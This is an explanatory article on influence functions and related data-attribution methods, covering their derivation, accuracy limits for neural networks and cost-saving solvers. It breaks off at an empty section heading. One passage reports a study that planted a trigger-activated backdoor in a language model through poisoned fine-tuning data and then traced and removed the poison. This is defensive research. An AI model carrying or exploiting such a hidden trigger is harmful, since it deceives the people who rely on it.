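# Influence functions and related methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

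## What influence functions estimate and how they are derived

An influence function is a formula for estimating how much one data point affects the result of a statistical procedure. Machine learning researchers use influence functions to trace a trained model's behaviour back to its training data. They choose one of the model's outputs, such as a misclassified photograph or a paragraph from a chatbot, and compute a score for each training example without retraining the model. The score estimates how the output would have changed if that example had been missing.

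Influence functions belong to a field called data attribution. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks any attribution into a behaviour to explain, a unit of training data to score (a word, a document, a whole source) and a measure that connects the two. People use the scores to select training data, find the origin of a stated fact, detect tampering and value a data provider's contribution.

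### The counterfactual behind the question

There is no obvious way to tell which training examples caused a model's behaviour, because every example affects the same shared parameters. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) made the question precise by asking how the model's predictions would change if a given example had not been in the training data.

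The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For a language model, the loss on a text is high when the model gives that text a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the training set small. The query is the output or test item whose causes someone wants to find. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the loss on the query after training without the example, minus the loss after training with it. A positive effect means the example helped the model on the query.

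Measuring the leave-one-out effect directly takes one full retraining per training example, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* is infeasible for a large language model. Randomness in training also makes the effect hard to measure. Neural networks start from random parameters and see their data in random order, and parallel hardware can add small differences, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If one run includes an example and another lacks it, the difference in loss reflects both the effect of the example and the randomness of the two runs. Averaging over many runs with the example and many without it removes the randomness, but takes many times more computation. Sindlinger and colleagues list this sensitivity to randomness among the reasons why researchers have begun to doubt whether the leave-one-out effect is the right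 target.

Influence functions use calculus to avoid retraining the model. They estimate how the trained model's parameters would change if one training example were given slightly less weight.

### From robust statistics to machine learning

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces the precursors of influence functions to an expansion that Richard von Mises published in the 1940s, and credits Louis Jaeckel with a 1972 version called the "infinitesimal jackknife". The term "influence function" comes from the statistician Frank Hampel. His article *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats an estimator, such as an average, as a function of the whole distribution of the data and takes its first derivative. Hampel was concerned with robustness, meaning how much a few bad observations can distort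 an estimate. A single extreme value can shift the mean of a sample by any amount but barely moves the median, and the derivative quantifies this difference.

Regression analysts developed a similar idea for a more practical purpose. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) wanted to find which rows of a dataset most affect a fitted regression. The natural check is to delete each row and fit again, which takes n + 1 regressions for n rows. Cook used an algebraic identity that gives every deletion result exactly from the original fit. One test case, which used six economic variables to predict US employment from 1947 to 1962, showed that an influential point need not be badly fitted. Removing 1951 changed the estimates most, but the usual diagnostics would have missed it because the largest standardised residual belonged to 1956, whose removal had much less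 effect.

*Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) brought the two lines of work together. In 1981 Daryl Pregibon extended the deletion diagnostics to logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The problems were small, and Koh and Liang mention an example from Cook and Weisberg's work with 24 observations and 10 parameters. In 2017 Koh and Liang computed the same quantity for modern machine-learning models without writing out the large matrix it involves, and checked the results by retraining some small models.

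### The derivation

Write θ for the parameters, ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

for the average training loss over n examples. Two derivatives matter. The gradient of the loss on one example is a vector with an entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Call it g_z for a training example and g_q for the query. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of L. It describes curvature: how steeply the average loss climbs as the parameters leave the minimum in each direction.

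Start by giving one example z a little extra weight ε. The parameters that minimise the new objective depend on ε, so write them as θ(ε):

θ(ε) minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ).

At ε = 0, this is the model as trained. At ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which removes the example. (The remaining sum is still divided by n rather than n − 1, but that does not move the minimum.) The method estimates the effect of this removal from the effect of changing ε very slightly from zero.

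At a minimum the gradient is zero. For every small ε, then,

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this condition with respect to ε. The chain rule turns the left-hand term into H · dθ/dε, and the product rule splits the other into two pieces:

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) + ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ(ε)) · dθ/dε = 0.

Now set ε = 0. The last piece vanishes, the middle one becomes g_z, and solving for the rate of change gives

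dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z.

That is how fast the parameters move as z gains weight. To get from parameters to the query, apply the chain rule once more: the loss on the query changes at the rate g_qᵀ · dθ/dε = −g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z. Finally, multiply by the change in weight that stands for removal, ε = −1/n:

**influence score = (1/n) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.**

A positive score means the example helped, since the loss on the query would rise without it. The sign convention varies between papers. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, as statisticians generally do, so their quantity has a minus sign. Deng and colleagues report the effect of removing the example, which gives the expression above.

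The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, that its Hessian is invertible, and that the parameters are at the minimum. These conditions generally hold when the average loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and training has converged. Neural networks usually don't meet them.

If H were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of two gradients, which is large when a small training step on z would also lower the loss on the query. H⁻¹ reweights this comparison by magnifying directions in which the training loss is flat. In those directions the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly, so one example can move the model a long way.

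Koh and Liang showed why both the gradient and the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, matter, using a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. In that model, the gradient on an example is its input multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so an image that the model already classifies correctly with confidence has almost no influence. When they left out that probability, many images that should have scored near zero appeared highly influential. When they left out H⁻¹, every training image with the query's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹ included, many images of the query's own digit were harmful, which similarity between inputs would not have shown.

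### A worked example with three points

A simple example is a line through the origin, y = θx, fitted with squared-error loss ½(θx − y)² to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 23/14 ≈ 1.643. The first two points alone would give a slope of 1, and the third raises it.

Removing (3, 6) leaves points that lie exactly on y = x, so the slope falls to 1, a change of −0.643. The gradient on (3, 6) is (3 × 1.643 − 6) × 3 = −3.214 and the Hessian is 14/3. The formula therefore estimates a change of (1/3) × (3/14) × (−3.214) = −0.230, which has the right sign but is only about a third of the actual change.

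The formula is much more accurate for (1, 1). Removing that point changes the slope by +0.0495, and the formula gives +0.0459. The table adds the remaining point and the effect on a query, (2, 2), whose loss under the full fit is 0.827.

| Point removed | Leverage | Change in θ, formula | Change in θ, refit | Change in query loss, formula | Change in query loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.0459 | +0.0495 | +0.118 | +0.132 |
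| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +0.184 | +0.257 | +0.472 | +0.793 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | −0.230 | −0.643 | −0.590 | −0.827 |

Leverage, a standard quantity in regression, measures how strongly a point's own target controls the fitted value at that point. For this model it is x² divided by the sum of all the squares. Leverage also accounts for the whole error in θ, so dividing by one minus the leverage gives the exact values. For the two points here, −0.230 divided by 1 − 9/14 is −0.643, and 0.0459 divided by 1 − 1/14 is 0.0495. Cook used this identity to avoid the n + 1 regressions.

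*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) shows that, to first order, deleting a point is the same as keeping it and moving its target onto the model's current prediction. This helps explain the formula's error. The fitted line passes through 4.929 at x = 3, and replacing (3, 6) with (3, 4.929) and refitting changes the slope by −0.230, exactly the formula's estimate. The moved point no longer pulls the line upwards, but it is still far out at x = 3, so it limits how far the line moves. Actually deleting the point removes both effects.

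In the derivation, the term containing ∇²ℓ(z, θ) vanished at ε = 0. Keeping it means using the Hessian of the data that remain after removal, and the result is called a single Newton step. In the example, the sum of squares drops from 14 to 5, so the step is −3.214/5 = −0.643. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the Newton step is always exact when the loss is quadratic. It takes more computation than the influence function because each new set of removed examples needs a new inverse, whereas the influence function uses the same inverse for every set.

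An influence function is a tangent line to the true curve at ε = 0, so it becomes less accurate as the change grows. Removing an example is a small change when the example has low leverage, which depends on more than the size of the dataset. In linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters d, so the average over n examples is d/n. For logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs, Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step, for one randomly chosen example, scales as d^(3/2)/n², while the Newton step's own error scales as d/n² (both up to logarithmic factors, and for d well below √n). The influence estimate's error is therefore larger by a factor of about √d.

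Rubinstein and Hopkins turned the leverage correction into a practical method in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025). They tested it on logistic regressions for images, email and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. As in the three-point example, ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of removing data, while the rescaled estimates were close to the result of refitting. The two methods agreed when there were far more examples than parameters, or when strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) kept the model from changing much.

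The last two columns of the table involve a further approximation. The formula treats the path of the parameters as straight, and it separately treats the query loss as linear in the parameters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps, and the same can be done for (3, 6). The true parameter change there is −0.643. Applying the linear estimate of the query loss to that change gives −1.653, twice the real drop of 0.827, because the loss flattens out near its minimum. The published formula gives −0.590 because it understates the parameter change and overstates how much each unit of change affects the loss. These errors partly cancel, so a score can be close to the truth partly by luck, and correcting only one error may make the score worse.

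### Adding up scores for a group

Most practical questions concern groups of examples, such as everything from one website or everything by one author. Researchers usually estimate a group's influence by adding up its members' scores. This follows from the formula, because the estimated change is linear in the weights on the examples, so the gradients of the removed examples sum. It also makes searching easy, since the hundred examples whose joint removal has the largest predicted effect are the hundred with the highest scores.

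The effects of real retraining do not add up in this way. Heo and colleagues stress that additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of the true effect. Near-duplicates illustrate the difference. Suppose the dataset above contained (3, 6) twice, which would make the best slope 1.783. Removing one copy changes the slope by only −0.140, because the other copy still keeps it high. Removing both changes it by −0.783, nearly three times the sum of the two separate effects. The two influence scores add up to −0.170, which is even further from the true effect. Similarly, if a text appears on a thousand web pages, each page could have a negligible leave-one-out effect even though the text has a large effect overall.

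Koh and Liang left open how well influence functions predict the effect of removing a group of training points, such as all the patients from one hospital. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression on five datasets. They built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points, and put similar points together in many of them to make the test as hard as possible. Predicted and actual effects differed considerably in size but ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Predictions were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on the test point, where one would expect the linear approximation of the loss to make predictions larger. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples, so the ranking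 is not guaranteed to be as accurate for other datasets and models.

Heo and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the curvature of the query loss, which adds a term for each pair of examples in the group. The estimate then no longer treats two examples that push the model the same way as independent. On six combinations of dataset and model, up to a small image network, its rankings of groups were closer to the retrained results than those from plain sums. But it does not correct the error in the parameter path. For the single removal of (3, 6), it would change the estimate from −0.590 to −0.485, further from the true −0.827.

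### The linear datamodeling score

Additivity also underlies the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the most common measure for comparing attribution methods. In *Datamodels* (2022), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained many models on random subsets of one dataset and fitted a linear rule that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its subset. The rule's coefficients are themselves good attribution scores, but an accurate fit can require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. In *TRAK* (2023), Park, Georgiev and colleagues adapted the experiment into the LDS, a test that can be applied to any attribution method.

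To compute the LDS for a query, one draws m random subsets of the training data, each containing a fraction α of the examples (for instance, one half), trains a model on each subset, and records its loss on the query. For each subset, the sum of the influence scores of the examples left out is the predicted rise in the query loss. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the m predictions and the m measured losses. It is 1 if the method puts all the subsets in the right order, and around 0 if its order is no better than chance. Averaging over many queries gives one figure for the method. Park and colleagues sum the scores of the included examples instead, which gives the same information because the total over the whole training set is fixed. They estimate that between 100 and 500 models are needed.

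The LDS can also be computed for the three-point example. With α = 2/3 there are three possible subsets, each leaving out one point, and the table already gives the predicted and measured changes for the query (2, 2). The predicted changes are −0.590, +0.118 and +0.472, and the measured changes are −0.827, +0.132 and +0.793. The order is the same, so the LDS is a perfect 1, although the predictions are between 11% and 40% too small in magnitude.

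The LDS ignores scale by design. Geertsema and Geertsema point out that, because it is a rank correlation, multiplying every score by a thousand would leave it unchanged. That is acceptable for someone who wants a list of the documents most worth reading, but not for someone who wants to know how far the loss would rise without a given document. A high LDS is also weak evidence that the score for any one example is accurate. The test removes a large random share of the data at a time, so errors in individual scores can average out over thousands of examples, and a method can do well while misjudging the effect of leaving out a particular example.

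Training is also random, so a network trained twice on the same subset gives two different losses on the query, and no attribution score can predict the difference. With one run per subset, even ideal scores would fall short of 1, and the shortfall depends on how large the training noise is relative to the effect of changing the subset. Averaging several runs per subset raises the maximum toward 1, but each extra run per subset requires another m trainings.

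## What the theory guarantees for neural networks

The derivation of the influence score assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, that the Hessian there is invertible, and that the change to the data is small enough for a linear approximation to capture its effect. Regularised logistic regression meets the first three conditions. Neural networks can't be relied on to meet any of the four, so the derivation does not guarantee that the score approximates the leave-one-out effect for them. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what the formula does estimate.

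### How the assumptions fail

A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started. There is therefore no single "model trained without this example". Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, proved that at any point where the gradient of the training loss is zero and the Hessian is invertible, a slight change in one example's weight moves that point slightly, at the rate the formula gives. But retraining from scratch may lead to an entirely different point.

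Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Further training would then change the model even if no data were removed. Suppose that training on the three-point regression had stopped at a slope of 1.5 instead of the best value, 1.643. Training to the minimum without the point (1, 1) raises the slope by 0.192, to 1.692. Training to the minimum with the point would have raised it by 0.143, so the removal accounts for only 0.049 of the rise.

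The Hessian of a network is rarely safe to invert. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along particular directions. Most are close to zero, so inverting the matrix means dividing by tiny numbers. Others are negative, so the loss curves downwards in those directions and the parameters are not at a minimum. In an image network that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5.

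Removing even one example out of a million can change the parameters too much for a linear approximation to be accurate, because training may amplify small differences in the data.

### What damping does to the target

The usual remedy for a bad Hessian is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where λ is small and positive. Along a direction with curvature h, the formula then divides by h + λ instead of h. With λ = 0.001, the contribution from a direction of curvature 1 hardly changes, while the contribution from a direction of curvature 0.0001 falls to about one-eleventh of its original size. If λ is very large, curvature has almost no effect and the scores rank examples by the plain dot product of gradients.

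Damping also changes the quantity being estimated, as Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out. The damped score is the exact rate of change for a different objective:

L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ\*‖²,

where θ\* are the trained parameters. The last term penalises any movement away from them. Real retraining has no such penalty, so a larger λ makes the inversion more stable but takes the target further from the leave-one-out effect.

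A small λ does not cure negative curvature. Schioppa and colleagues used regularisation of about 0.0001 in the network whose lowest eigenvalue was −5. Dividing by −4.9999 gives that direction's contribution the wrong sign, and a λ above 5 would swamp most of the useful curvature. Researchers therefore often replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian,

G = (1/n) Σ Jᵢᵀ Hᵢ Jᵢ,

where Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Hᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. This treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, G has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive λ makes G + λI invertible.

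Schioppa and colleagues suggest freezing the parameters along the flat directions and computing influence only where the curvature is large. This prevents an example from moving the model along a flat direction, whereas damping only limits how far it can move.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues divided the difference between leave-one-out retraining and the influence estimate into five steps. They trained a network, removed one of 20 randomly chosen examples, and then optimised a series of objectives, each adding one more of the formula's assumptions. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs at each step, for an image classifier (ResNet-20 on handwritten digits) and a two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text.

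| Source of the difference | What changes at this step | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining begins from the trained parameters, not the original random ones | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | The objective gains the damping penalty | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | A loss that the trained model already minimises replaces the training loss | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation | A tangent line replaces the true response | 0.001 | 5.0 |
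| Solver | An approximate calculation replaces the exact inverse | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five components rounded to zero at three decimal places. For neural networks, the first three dominated. Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" and only the last two "errors", because the gaps come from estimating a different quantity, not from estimating that quantity badly.

They call that quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, finished or not, and let f(x, θ) be the network's output on input x. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

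(1/n) Σ Dᵢ( f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ) ) + ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

with ε = −1/n for a removal. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at output y lies above its tangent at the old output yˢ:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ (y − yˢ).

When the loss is convex in the outputs, Dᵢ is never negative and equals zero at y = yˢ. The trained parameters therefore minimise the whole objective at ε = 0, even if training stopped early. For squared error, Dᵢ is ½(y − yˢ)², so the model's own predictions replace the labels.

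The PBRF is the model that results from raising the loss on z while keeping the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to their values in the trained model. This only partly undoes the example's effect, so the result may differ from a model that never saw the example. In the regression that stopped at 1.5, with no damping, undoing (1, 1) in this way moves the slope by +0.038, and the influence formula gives +0.036. Neither figure includes the 0.143 that comes only from training for longer.

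The case for treating the PBRF as the real target is partly algebraic. If we linearise the network's outputs and the loss on z in the parameters, and make the divergence term quadratic in those outputs, the solution of the simplified PBRF objective is exactly the damped Gauss–Newton influence formula. The formula therefore differs from the PBRF only by linearisation and solver errors. Bae and colleagues also compared predicted changes in test loss with measured ones for five networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digit images. The correlations ran from −0.55 to 0.45 against retraining from the original initialisation and from 0.81 to 0.99 against the PBRF, although one network's rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. These figures are rough because they rest on 20 removals per network.

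Close agreement with the PBRF shows that the formula computes something well defined, but whether that quantity is useful depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that the usual applications do not need exact leave-one-out effects. In their test, ranking training images by PBRF scores uncovered over 80% of deliberately mislabelled ones within the first 20% inspected. That is enough for cleaning a dataset, but it is much weaker support for claiming that a model would have behaved differently had a document been left out. The linearisation error also rose sharply as they removed more examples, so the match with the PBRF is less reliable for large groups.

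The PBRF has nonetheless become the standard justification for applying the formula to neural networks. Roger Grosse and colleagues adopted it, with the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), and *Steering by Influence* (2026) relies on the same argument.

### Influence over a limited number of training steps

Schioppa and colleagues locate the main failure elsewhere, in the assumption that a small change in the data has a proportionally small effect on the parameters. They compared two training runs that differ only in the weight ε on some examples, and proved that the distance between the final parameters is at most

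C ε S (1 + exp(2AS)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. Because S grows with every step, the bound grows exponentially as training continues.

An upper bound might be far too pessimistic, so researchers measured how far the parameters moved apart. They continued training BERT, a language model, on a sentiment task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with extra weight on 16 examples. They fixed the data order and all random choices, so training randomness can't explain the result. The parameters still diverged exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

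In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the influence scores correlated strongly with the actual changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high, and it also declined. The researchers conclude that influence scores predict the effect of a short period of fine-tuning on reweighted data and should not be judged against retraining from scratch.

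This account and the PBRF both treat the score as describing a small move away from the finished model. The PBRF limits the move with a penalty, while this account limits the number of steps. Bae and colleagues note that, for quadratic losses, stopping early acts much like such a penalty. The two papers seem to disagree about linearisation because they tested it under different conditions. Bae and colleagues found that it caused only a minor error with the penalties in place, whereas Schioppa and colleagues let the parameters move freely and found that the first-order approximation broke down. A small linearisation error around the PBRF is therefore not evidence that the approximation holds during ordinary retraining.

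### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by considering many models near the trained one. They give each parameter setting a probability density proportional to

exp( −Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ\*‖² ).

Models with low training loss are more probable, and γ keeps them close to the trained parameters θ\*. Extra weight on example z makes models with a high loss on z less probable. Differentiating the average query loss with respect to that weight gives minus the covariance of the two losses. For a removal the sign flips:

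**Bayesian influence score = Cov( ℓ(z, θ), ℓ(q, θ) ).**

The score is positive if the nearby models that do badly on z also tend to do badly on the query. (Kreer and colleagues use the opposite sign.) The definition does not require an invertible Hessian, and Kreer and colleagues also apply it to models that have not reached a minimum. When the distribution is approximately Gaussian, the score's leading term is the ordinary damped influence score, with λ = γ/n. Further terms account for the curvature of the two losses.

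The covariance predicts yet another quantity, the change in average loss over a whole distribution of models. In the three-point regression with γ = 0, the covariance for (1, 1) and the query (2, 2) is 0.128, between the ordinary score of 0.118 and the refitted value of 0.132. For (3, 6) it is −0.499, further from the refitted value of −0.827 than the ordinary score of −0.590. Removing (3, 6) also makes the distribution wider, and its average query loss falls by only 0.569. Kreer and colleagues relate their method to *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, which studies the distribution of possible trained models.

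Computing the covariance requires samples of nearby models. Kreer and colleagues draw them by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from the trained parameters, each step is

θ ← θ − (s/2) [ nβ ḡ(θ) + γ(θ − θ\*) ] + noise,

where ḡ is the average gradient on a random batch, s is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance s. The setting β controls how strongly the training loss holds the samples in place. At every step the program records the loss on each training example and each query, and the covariances come directly from these records. The runs used between a few hundred and 15,000 samples.

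Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining a ResNet with about two million parameters on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10. Its linear datamodeling scores (LDS) matched those of EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the Hessian, and were higher when the dataset was small. Both methods beat plain gradient dot products. The scores varied substantially across five repeats of the whole experiment. Kreer and colleagues consider two explanations: the LDS may be an unreliable measure, or influence functions may miss the true effect of individual examples.

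The Bayesian method did worse on language. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, on Wikipedia text, the method's best LDS in a wide search over settings was 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient dot products. They attribute the low score to the sampler, whose usual convergence guarantees may not apply to neural networks. They also ran the method on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but only compared computing requirements and inspected examples, without retraining.

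Even with better sampling, the score would still depend on β and γ, which are part of its definition, and there is no theory for choosing them. The choice may even affect the score's sign. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated training images of oranges as helpful and EK-FAC rated them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another.

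### Behaviour, intervention and training process

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score has no definite meaning until someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the intervention and the imagined training process. The behaviour could be the loss on the query or the model's preference for one answer. The intervention could be deleting an example or increasing its weight. The training process could be complete retraining, a single gradient step or a move to the nearest new minimum. Two methods may therefore disagree because they estimate different things or because one is inaccurate.

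To separate these causes, Li and colleagues used a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. This model's training loss has a unique minimum, so they could compute the effects accurately. They changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the comparison on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

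| Choice that changes | Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
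| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

A logit is the raw score a model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. The hard margin is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest competing one. The soft margin is a smoothed version that always rises as the loss falls, so using it in place of the loss cannot change the ranking. Taking five steps instead of one gave almost the same ranking. Any of the three choices can change an exact ranking, but some changes to them leave it the same.

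The last row matters most for influence functions. Even in a model that satisfies the classical assumptions, the inverse-Hessian ranking barely resembled the ranking from a single gradient step. Heavy damping brings the inverse-Hessian ranking close to the gradient-step ranking, so the choice of λ can determine which examples rank highest. The near-zero agreement between removal and reweighting on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because that network has no unique minimum and the comparison relied on optimising again from the trained parameters. Some of the disagreement may therefore be numerical noise.

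When Li and colleagues held all three choices fixed, the approximate rankings matched the exact ones less closely as the perturbation grew. The logit was an exception for single steps, because in logistic regression it is linear in the parameters.

They then tested whether the choice of behaviour matters in practice by planting a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a language model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 of these, a trigger phrase appeared with a context label meant to activate the backdoor, and the training answer was wrong. Another 500 had the trigger with a different label and kept the correct answer, so the trigger alone did not identify the poisoned examples. The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of test questions that had both the trigger and the activating label.

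Li and colleagues scored how well each ranking separated poisoned examples from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random order gets about 0.1. The best method was TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training. It scored 0.481 when the measured behaviour was the loss on the whole response, 0.782 for the answer margin and 0.872 for the answer logit. Response loss probably scored lowest because it also averages over every word of the explanation, while the poison changes only the final answer. Removing the top tenth of examples in the best ranking and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed all the poisoned examples.

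The answer margin gave better results than response loss for all four attribution methods tested, and the answer logit gave the best results for three of them. But all but one of the methods started at chance level and reached only about 0.2, so a better choice of behaviour did not make a weak method work well. A suitable query was also essential, since no combination scored above 0.309 with queries that did not show the planted behaviour.

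No measure of behaviour was best in every test. In another experiment, Li and colleagues corrupted either the answers or the explanations in the training data. Answer logits and margins were best for finding wrong answers, while explanation loss was best for finding mismatched explanations. For mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, switching from loss to logit raised TracIn's score from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered an inverse-Hessian method's score from 0.535 to 0.421.

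Theory can identify what an influence score estimates, given the damping, the measured behaviour and the hypothetical training process, but it cannot yet determine how large the error is for a particular network. The error rates that Rubinstein and Hopkins proved apply to logistic regression. The bound from Schioppa and colleagues depends on a constant that they had to fit to completed training runs, and Bae and colleagues measured their five terms by optimising a new model for each removed example. For a large language model, no existing theorem turns an influence score into a useful bound on the leave-one-out effect, so measuring the error requires retraining.

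## How the calculation is made affordable for large models

No one can compute influence scores for a large language model directly from the formula (1/n) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z, because it would take too much memory and time. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, and storing its 10¹⁸ entries as 32-bit numbers would take 4 million terabytes. The gradient on one training example takes 4 GB, so the gradients on a million examples take 4 petabytes. Koh and Liang note that forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for p parameters and n examples. With a billion parameters, p³ alone is 10²⁷.

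Doing the calculation in the right order reduces the amount of computation. Because the Hessian is symmetric, one can solve for the vector s = H⁻¹ g_q and then take its dot product with each training gradient. Each query then needs only one multiplication by the inverse Hessian, however many training examples there are. Finding s and computing the gradient on every training example still take a lot of computation. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that computing the gradients takes about as much computation as one pass of training over the whole dataset, which often costs more than $1 million for a language model's pretraining (its initial training on a very large body of text).

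### Iterative solvers

Software can multiply a vector v by the Hessian H without constructing the full matrix. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Software that computes gradients can compute this rate in about the same time as an ordinary gradient. Koh and Liang used these Hessian-vector products in two solvers.

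The first method, conjugate gradients, finds s by minimisation. When H has only positive eigenvalues, s minimises ½ sᵀHs − g_qᵀs, and the solver approaches it step by step. Each step needs one Hessian-vector product over the entire training set. An exact answer takes p steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

The second, LiSSA (linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm), replaces the full passes with small random samples. It relies on the series

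H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …,

which converges if the curvature in every direction is positive and at most 1. Rescaling the loss takes care of the upper limit. Starting from r₀ = g_q, the algorithm repeats

r_j = g_q + (I − H_j) r_{j−1},

where H_j is the Hessian on a randomly chosen example or batch. How many steps it needs depends on the flattest directions. Where the curvature is 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, and seven terms come within 1% of the limit, 2. Where the curvature is 0.001, a thousand terms still fall 37% short. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping.

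Koh and Liang ran LiSSA on a logistic regression with 55,000 handwritten digits. Ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate scores, and the method was much faster than conjugate gradients. It has worked less well on neural networks. When Park and colleagues used it as a baseline for image and text classifiers, they had to restrict it to the last layer, because with more layers it either diverged or ran out of memory. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, timed both solvers on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters. Unlike in Koh and Liang's experiment, LiSSA was slower, taking 75 minutes to score 500 training examples for one query, while conjugate gradients took 15.

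Both solvers must start again for every new query. Arnoldi iteration, which Schioppa and colleagues applied to influence functions in 2022, avoids this by finding the directions of greatest curvature once and keeping only those. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the method had made possible the largest earlier applications, which were to image models with 300 million parameters. But in a test by Bao and colleagues, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking from conjugate gradients.

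### Building the curvature matrix from gradients

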